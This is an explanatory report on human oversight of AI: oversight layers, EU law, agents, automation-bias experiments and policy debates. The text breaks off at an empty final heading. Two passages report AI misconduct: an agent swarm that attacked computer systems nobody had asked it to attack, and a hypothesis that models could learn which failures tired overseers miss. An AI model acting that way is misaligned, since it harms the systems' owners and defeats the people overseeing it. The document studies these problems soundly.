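# Are humans ready to oversee AI deployment, and what would preparation take?

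## What overseeing an AI system involves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist who checks a computer's reading of a scan before signing the report, and a regulator who reviews accident reports about a medical device and can take it off the market. Organisations rely on such people because AI systems fail in ways that their makers do not fully predict. A system may misread an unusual case, lose accuracy as conditions diverge from its training data, or treat one group of people worse than another. Attackers can also manipulate it.

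Researchers have studied for decades how people supervise automatic machinery in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, but they have been slower to agree on what supervising an AI system involves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed answer, which twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and neighbouring fields worked out after a seminar in Germany in 2025. They define oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign the task to someone and prepare that person for it. A nurse who happens to notice a strange output is useful but is not an overseer. Oversight is also often shared between several people or organisations. It consists of monitoring and intervening, and its effectiveness depends on whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature on a form is not enough.

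An overseer is anyone with this task, from a clinician checking one output to a regulator checking a company. The overseer need not be the system's user. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mental-health chatbot whose user is a patient and whose overseers are staff who watch the conversation for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. In other settings, one person is both user and overseer, as the radiologist is.

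### Three layers, and one missed bleed

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Overseers in every layer repeat the same steps: they monitor, assess the risk, decide, and either intervene or leave things alone. They can also pass a problem to another layer when they can't fix it themselves.

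One of the framework's worked examples is an AI tool that examines head scans and flags suspected bleeding in the brain.

| Layer | Who watches | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The image, the tool's flag and probability score, earlier scans, the patient's history | One output: ignore or override the flag, correct the report, alert the neurosurgeons |
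| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff, the tool's designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times, usually weekly or monthly | The tool's use in the hospital: retrain it, limit it to some patients, suspend it |
| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Audits, adverse-event notices, negligence claims | The product: order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

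Suppose that the tool tends to miss bleeding in patients who have recently had surgery. Gaube and colleagues expect such tools to do worse on these patients' scans. When the tool misses a bleed, it doesn't flag the scan, so the scan gets no priority in the queue. A radiologist reads it late in a busy shift, with nothing highlighted, and is slightly reassured that the tool found nothing. If the radiologist sees the bleed anyway, this patient gets treatment, but the tool will still miss the next one because the radiologist can't change it. The safety team can, but a single miss looks like chance, so the team needs enough reports to see that the misses share a cause. The regulator can act for every hospital that uses the product, but it is the last to learn of the problem.

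So the people who see the most have the least power to stop the system. The upper layers of oversight also depend on the lowest, the radiologists. If radiologists are accepting the tool's misses, a safety team that counts overrides will see a low number and be reassured when it ought to worry. The team needs a check that doesn't depend on the radiologists' judgment at the time, such as a later audit of the same scans. Even then, Gaube and colleagues warn, logs may be incomplete, averages may hide clinically important errors, and staff may come to treat a recurring fault as normal.

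### What counts as success

The same framework describes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, the AI system breaks down or reaches the limit of what it can do, and a person takes over. If the head-scan tool goes offline, radiologists go back to reading the queue unaided, which works as long as they know it is offline and can still do the work. Error detection is harder because the system keeps running and may give no sign of trouble, so the overseer has to pick out the bad output from the good ones and decide whether to override it. Synergy means the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which requires the overseer to leave correct outputs unchanged as well.

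A little arithmetic shows how far apart error detection and synergy can be. Take a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 scans and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer who corrects 60 of those errors has a catch rate of 60%, the catch rate being the share of an AI system's errors that an overseer detects and corrects. If the same overseer also overturns 80 of the 900 correct answers, 120 scans end up with the wrong result, which is worse than if nobody had checked. Write *e* for the tool's error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of correct answers that the overseer wrongly overturns. Checking then improves on the tool alone only if

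*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

With the numbers above, *f* has to stay below about 7%. For a tool that errs on only 1% of scans, the same catch rate lowers that limit to about 0.6% of the correct answers. As a system improves, needless intervention does more harm relative to the errors left to catch. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. A hospital may gladly accept several false alarms for each bleed that a radiologist catches.

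### What an overseer needs

Ditz and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sterz and others, list four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need to know enough about the system and about what their interventions will do. They need causal power, the ability to change what the system does. They need self-control, which fatigue or a threat from another person can take away. They also need fitting intentions. An overseer with poor working conditions may stop caring, and a malicious one may have sought the post to do damage.

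Gaube and colleagues break the knowledge condition down further, into whether the right information reaches the overseer, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. These problems have different remedies. If the system keeps no usable logs, training will not help. If overseers overlook a warning on the screen, a clearer display or targeted practice might help. If they see the warning but misjudge it, they may need firmer standards for what counts as a failure, along with feedback on how their past decisions turned out.

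To prevent harm, overseers need cues to a problem before the harm occurs and enough time to respond. An overseer with a full caseload may be unable to check a doubtful output. Employers can make this worse with productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the machine's answer quickly.

This report therefore counts overseers as ready when they can notice and judge a failure, have the power and time to stop it, and have shown this in a test. Johann Laux, who leads a research project on the law of oversight, explained why a test is needed in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026. Laux imagined appointing a colleague as overseer and handing over two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad and what to look out for. The employer could then tick the box for instruction, but someone would still have to test the colleague to learn whether they work as the instructions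 intended. Laux conceded that such testing is slow and expensive. Under this strict definition, a capable overseer whom nobody has tested is not ready, because neither the employer nor the public has grounds for relying on that person.

### What European law asks for

The European Union has made oversight a legal requirement for the AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk, among them some that employers, police forces and hospitals use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. Some safeguards the provider builds into the system; others the provider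 specifies and leaves to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. "As appropriate and proportionate", the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows that it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
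- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

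Article 14 covers the understanding and power parts of the definition of readiness fairly well, but it covers the rest less well. It calls for awareness of automation bias, but a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. None of the five abilities concerns time, fatigue or motivation. The article also sets no minimum catch rate and does not require anyone to test the overseers. Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, but Laux said in February 2026 that the European ones were lacking and that the International Organization for Standardization was far from finishing its own standard on oversight.

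### What AI agents change

The head-scan tool gives one output for one image, which the radiologist can also see. Overseeing an AI agent is different. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, with little human input. It may write a change to a program, run it, read the error messages, revise the code and install the result, rather than just recommend the change. A mistake at an early step can affect every later one, and some steps take effect in the world before anyone has looked at them. Using the stop button is also less simple, because an agent that halts halfway through moving records between databases may leave them in an unsafe state.

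Laux describes the human's position as shifting from "in the loop", where a person decides what to do with each recommendation, to "on the loop", where the system acts on its own recommendations while a person watches and steps in when something seems wrong.

The size of the tasks involved has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was around 50 minutes for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached a little over three hours by May 2026. That month, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview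 to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, along with a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

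A 16-hour time horizon means that an agent succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not that it runs alone for that long. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This makes oversight harder, because two working days' worth of work may arrive for review in well under a day, and someone has to find out which attempts failed.

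METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows improvement on real work too. It estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents remain weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. An overseer therefore cannot infer from an agent's record on one kind of task how closely to watch it on another.

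Gaube and colleagues' framework deals mainly with real-time oversight, and they acknowledge that it may not apply to systems in which several models or agents interact. They write that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible, and that containment may have to supplement it, through guardrails that developers put in place before deployment. Part of the overseer's work is then to decide, before the agent starts, which files, accounts and tools it may access.

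## Arguments about whether human oversight can keep pace

Long before AI agents existed, people doubted that humans could supervise automatic systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the problem for process plants and aircraft cockpits. Many later arguments about AI oversight start from its observation that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the parts they can practise least.

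### Why a better machine can leave a worse overseer

Designers automate whatever they can specify well enough, which leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that taking over requires an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average, because something unusual has gone wrong. But the operator on duty is likely to be out of practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall. People build up that knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. An operator who has not been running the plant also lacks a feel for its current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an emergency doesn't allow time for this.

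Watching is no easier. Bainbridge, citing studies of vigilance, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

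A firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator can't follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is also unclear why human judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer if it was not good enough to make the decision.

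Recent models have made that difficulty more pressing. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article that gives its author's view and not the Forum's, cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score about 65% and the leading model about 94%. If an expert and the model make unrelated mistakes, then when only one of them is right, it will be the model about nine times in ten. An expert who overrules the model at every disagreement will therefore introduce far more errors than they correct. However, checking an answer can be easier than producing one, just as it takes less skill to confirm that a document exists than to find it.

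Some of Bainbridge's points apply to AI better than others. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas someone reviewing loan decisions always has something to read. The point about lost practice applies better. The World Economic Forum article gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and raises the question of when that lawyer would stop noticing a strategic omission. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that maintained it. Employers can counter it, but doing so costs money. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

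### What an oversight rule can hide

If people cannot oversee algorithms effectively, laws that rely on them to do so may cause additional harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress officials' discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green's first objection to these policies is that most experiments have found people bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

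Green's second objection is that an oversight rule reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a tool it would not dare to run unattended. When the tool does harm, the employee who was supposed to catch the error takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the tool. His clearest example is from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies that produced the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it.

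In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS at sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court upheld the sentence under appeal, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because judges have no reason to see a score that may not change a sentence, and a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them, so its errors matter.

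Green opposes letting algorithms make government decisions alone. He would require each agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on a single decision. His proposal is also oversight in the broader sense, at the systemic and compliance layers that Gaube and colleagues describe.

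Good test results could answer Green's first objection for a particular tool and group of staff. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Test results would not answer the second objection, because even capable overseers can take the blame for a choice their managers made.

### Agents and the tired approver

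*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Its thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The person using an agent is usually also its overseer. They are trying to get their own work done while the agent repeatedly asks for permission and produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can properly read them. After a while, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests or that an agent will do what its plan describes. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose some of the skill that would help them spot a bad step.

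Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to this familiar account. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired overseers approve anything that reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next overseer even less careful. A model might also learn which failures users tend to miss. The loop is a hypothesis, and they do not measure it in a deployed system. They also observe that developers are moving towards feedback from other AI models, and take this as a further reason not to rely on human feedback as a corrective. But that shift would also weaken the loop, because fewer approvals from tired overseers would reach the training data.

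Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point is sound, but it doesn't show that people will fail to learn the harder task. The evidence of decline they cite in reply is still thin. It includes users' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that study didn't test oversight.

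Others object that oversight will become unnecessary as alignment improves, meaning as developers get better at making AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. They argue that training on human preferences would not align AI systems if the people expressing those preferences had stopped paying attention.

### The arithmetic of review

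A falling catch rate sounds like growing danger, but the harm also depends on how often the system errs and how many decisions it makes. If a system makes *N* decisions with error rate *e*, and overseers have catch rate *c*, the number of errors that get past them is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

The numbers in the table are invented. A company starts with a mediocre system and attentive reviewers. It then gets a much better system, its reviewers become less attentive, and finally it uses the system ten times as much. Each case takes one minute to check, and reviewers work eight hours a day without a break.

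| | Original system | Better system, less attention | Better system, ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Errors made | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors that pass | 60 | 14 | 140 |
| Errors that pass per 10,000 decisions | 60 | 14 | 14 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 21 | 21 | 208 |

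After the first change, the reviewers are much worse at their job, yet far fewer errors get through. Even if they caught none, only 20 would get through, a third of the original number. So evidence that overseers are becoming less attentive does not by itself show that an AI system is becoming more dangerous.

Growth in use can reverse the gain. Once volume rises more than about 4.3 times, more errors pass each day than at the start, although each decision is still safer than before. At ten times the volume, the better system makes 200 errors a day, as many as the original did, so the rise from 60 to 140 in errors that pass each day comes entirely from the lower catch rate. A customer deciding whether to trust the service would look at the risk per decision, while a regulator counting injuries would look at the total.

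The old catch rate would be hard to restore. A reviewer meets an error about every 50 minutes with the original system and about once per shift with the better one, which is much closer to the rare event that Bainbridge thought people could not watch for. The 208 reviewers together catch 60 errors a day, so each catches one every three and a half days on average. A minute per case may also be too little. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green mentions overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads as one reason oversight fails. At five minutes per case, this company would need more than 1,000 reviewers.

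The example treats all errors as equally harmful and ignores needless corrections. Accounting for either could make the better system look worse. The improvement may have removed the easy errors and left the damaging ones. If each remaining error does more than 4.3 times as much harm as before, the 14 errors do more harm in total than the original 60. Reviewers of the better system also catch only six errors a day at the lower volume, so if they wrongly overturn more than six of the 9,980 correct decisions, the company would make fewer mistakes without them.

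### Oversight without checking everything

The company in the example has somebody look at every decision. It could instead check a random sample carefully and watch totals such as complaints and reversals. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 sampled cases a day would take 21 reviewers, as many as the company had at the start. They would have time to think, and Bainbridge found that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

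Checking a random sample of an AI system's decisions works well for estimating how often it fails, but is unlikely to stop a particular failure. If a system makes 100,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two of the 200 errors, and the other 198 would go unseen. An auditor would have to check about 1,500 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. Sampling therefore suits decisions that someone can reverse later, such as refusing a refund, but not an agent that might delete records with no backup.

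Software can also select which cases people review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second system flags 5% of the 100,000 daily cases and that these contain 80% of the errors. About ten reviewers could check the flagged cases, of which roughly one in 31 would be wrong. If seeing errors more often brought the reviewers' catch rate back to 70%, 88 of the 200 daily errors would pass instead of 140.

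The weakness is that no person ever sees the 40 errors the second system misses. Two systems that learned from similar data may well miss the same things. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm applies here too, and the company would also have to send its reviewers a sample of the unflagged cases. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend automated checks among other remedies, agree that better tools are necessary but think they are not enough, because explanations can be wrong, users rarely study them closely, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

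Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. A bank that has to answer for results could decide whether more staff, better software or fewer deployments would prevent failures most cheaply. This partly answers Green's complaint about blame, because the firm that chose the system stays responsible. But someone has to discover the harm, trace it to the system and be able to make the firm pay. That is realistic for a wrong charge on a bank account, but much less so if the victims never learn that an AI system was involved or if the damage is greater than the firm could cover.

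### Should development slow down?

These replies all take the speed of AI development as given. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks it is too fast. In June 2026, he argued that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments and should require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly.

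Amodei gives two reasons. Since about the summer, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. His other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposes that:

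- every frontier company take in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access close to that of staff;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

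The idea has a precedent in Bainbridge, who considered plants that can fail within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond. Bainbridge advised against building such a plant if failure would be unacceptable and engineers could not build a reliable automatic response. Amodei does not go that far in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

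This position depends on rivals slowing down too. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes quick support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that the industry was still investing heavily in more capable systems. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), so the slowdown can last only as long as the American lead.

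It also matters how people use the time. The uses Amodei lists, such as alignment research, testing and better operations, are mainly work for AI companies and their evaluators, and would not train radiologists or staff regulators. Slower progress on new models would not limit the use of existing ones either. In the worked example, the final tenfold growth happens with no change to the system. But front-line overseers would have more time with each model before the next one replaces it, and so a better chance to learn how it fails.

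### Building institutions while deployment goes on

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise those who treat slowing AI capability progress as the main way to keep society safe. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast society changes. They want to reform institutions and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They concede that slowing the pace of change can give society valuable time, but they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

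Their view assumes that adoption will stay slow enough for institutions to reform. The first results from their own tests of open-ended AI research give this some support. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced, so AI may not take over such work as fast as it has taken over tasks with checkable answers. However, adoption is slow partly because humans review the work, and a firm in a hurry can approve it faster. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against other people's agents, since a target doesn't need to have adopted AI to be attacked, as in the incident that alarmed Amodei.

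If this position is right, the most useful preparations are outside the AI companies: trained staff, regulators who can act, and services that keep working when an AI system fails. The position gives little guidance on what to do if a dangerous model arrives before those are in place.

### Leaving it to the companies

The White House prefers to let companies supervise themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms President Trump offered technology executives in late September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Six of the executives signed an accord that day. It is voluntary but could later contribute to legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

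There is a reasonable case for this approach. Companies know their own systems better than officials do and can change a safeguard much faster than a legislature can change a law. A detailed rule may be out of date by the time the next model is released. Regulators with legal powers also depend on the industry. The World Economic Forum article says the European Union's AI Office has to get much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. Even Amodei, who wants legislation, argues that companies should set standards together in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

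Self-policing assumes a company loses enough from its failures to want to prevent them. Sometimes it does, because customers leave and victims sue. But when the harm falls on outsiders, the company may lose little, and competitors who skip a safeguard can release sooner. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic shortly before the September essay, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Self-policing also assumes companies look hard for failures and report what they find. Without access to their records, an outsider cannot tell whether a company that reports few failures has a safe system or weak monitoring.

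## Experiments on people checking AI output

At work, an overseer's catch rate is hard to know because nobody has a list of the errors that slipped through. Experimenters plant wrong answers, or use cases whose right answers they already know, and count how often people accept a wrong one. These studies are the most direct measurements of automation bias. They also detect the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that would have helped them.

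### Following bad advice, and missing what the machine missed

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error, a distinction that *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits to Mosier and others. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, often giving up a correct judgement to do so. For example, a radiologist might report a bleed that isn't there because the tool flagged one. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a radiologist overlooks a real bleed because the tool didn't flag it.

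Most of the experiments below measure only commission, largely because it is easier to measure than omission. The experimenter asks for a judgement, shows wrong advice and sees whether the person switches. To measure omission, the experimenter needs cases that contain a problem the system doesn't flag. People miss problems without a machine too, so a second group has to check the same cases unaided. The cases also have to be mixed with many ordinary ones, or participants will guess that there is a problem whenever the system flags nothing.

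*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) divided 78 professional data annotators into three groups of 26. The first group worked without AI. The second reviewed suggestions from an AI tuned to avoid false detections, which therefore missed more, and the third reviewed suggestions from an AI tuned to miss as little as possible. Comparing the first two groups can show whether people overlook more when they review an AI's suggestions than when they work without one.

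The gap in the evidence matters because omissions may be common. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given one task leave out other safety-critical findings that they would otherwise mention. Its prediction that clinicians won't recover those findings on their own is inferred from older research on automation bias, not measured.

### When correcting an error takes effort

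The largest experiment on plain error-checking is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

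Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to click. Those who had to type let more errors through but also overturned fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were. An employer who makes staff justify each override should expect the extra work to discourage both good and bad corrections, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong.

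Participants' knowledge made a much bigger difference. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were printed on every screen. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted the figure.

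Offering the most accurate 10% of participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 everyone received for the task, made no clear difference. Participants whose first three tables had wrong figures were no more watchful afterwards than those whose first three had correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying hard but were held back by the difficulty of the task. If so, an employer would gain more from teaching reviewers the rules than from offering them bonuses for accuracy.

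Participants who had said in an earlier survey that they were wary of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they missed fewer errors. However, fewer than half of the participants had taken that survey. The result is also a weak reason to hire sceptics, because the test favoured suspicion. Four of every seven figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would score 57% and accepting everything would score 43%.

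Under the break-even rule from the head-scan example, a reviewer in this test who catches 60% of errors does better than the unchecked AI as long as they overturn fewer than 80% of the correct answers. If the AI erred only 2% of the time, that limit would fall to about 1.2%. The sceptics also overturned more correct figures, so they might well be the worse reviewers of an AI that rarely errs.

### Wrong advice to people who should know better

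Wrong advice also affects doctors, who have far more training and far more at stake than crowdworkers checking emissions tables. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in judging a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

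Examiners scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

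These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a single case, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three untouched cases, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given wrong advice on half their cases did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so the 20-hour course may still have helped these doctors, though it did not fully protect them from wrong advice.

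The drop can be much steeper. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers went from 79.7% to 19.8%. Part of this gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, not harm from wrong ones, but experience still protected the readers only partly.

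Doctors are more likely to accept a language model's wrong answer when the model cites a source that seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if none of the cited sources seemed to support the model's answer, but only 35% of the time if at least one did. Supporting citations also made physicians more willing to take correct advice, raising adoption from 34% to 77%. Physicians were reasonably treating the citations as evidence, but a model can attach a plausible source to a wrong answer. Asking for citations is therefore a weak safeguard unless someone also checks that the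 source settles the question.

### Cadets and the public

Some people resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

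In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything needed for a correct answer, members of the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. Kahn and colleagues estimate the rates at 18.2% and 8.3% when only trials with wrong advice are counted.

The cadets also responded to better cues, switching almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. Similarly, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment in which wrong advice affected clinicians' accuracy equally whether it was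 labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, in which case telling staff to distrust machines would not address the cause.

The cadets' result can't be confidently credited to West Point's teaching, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising aircraft requires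 no knowledge of technology, but people's trust in AI may also have changed between the two tests.

### Turning down good advice

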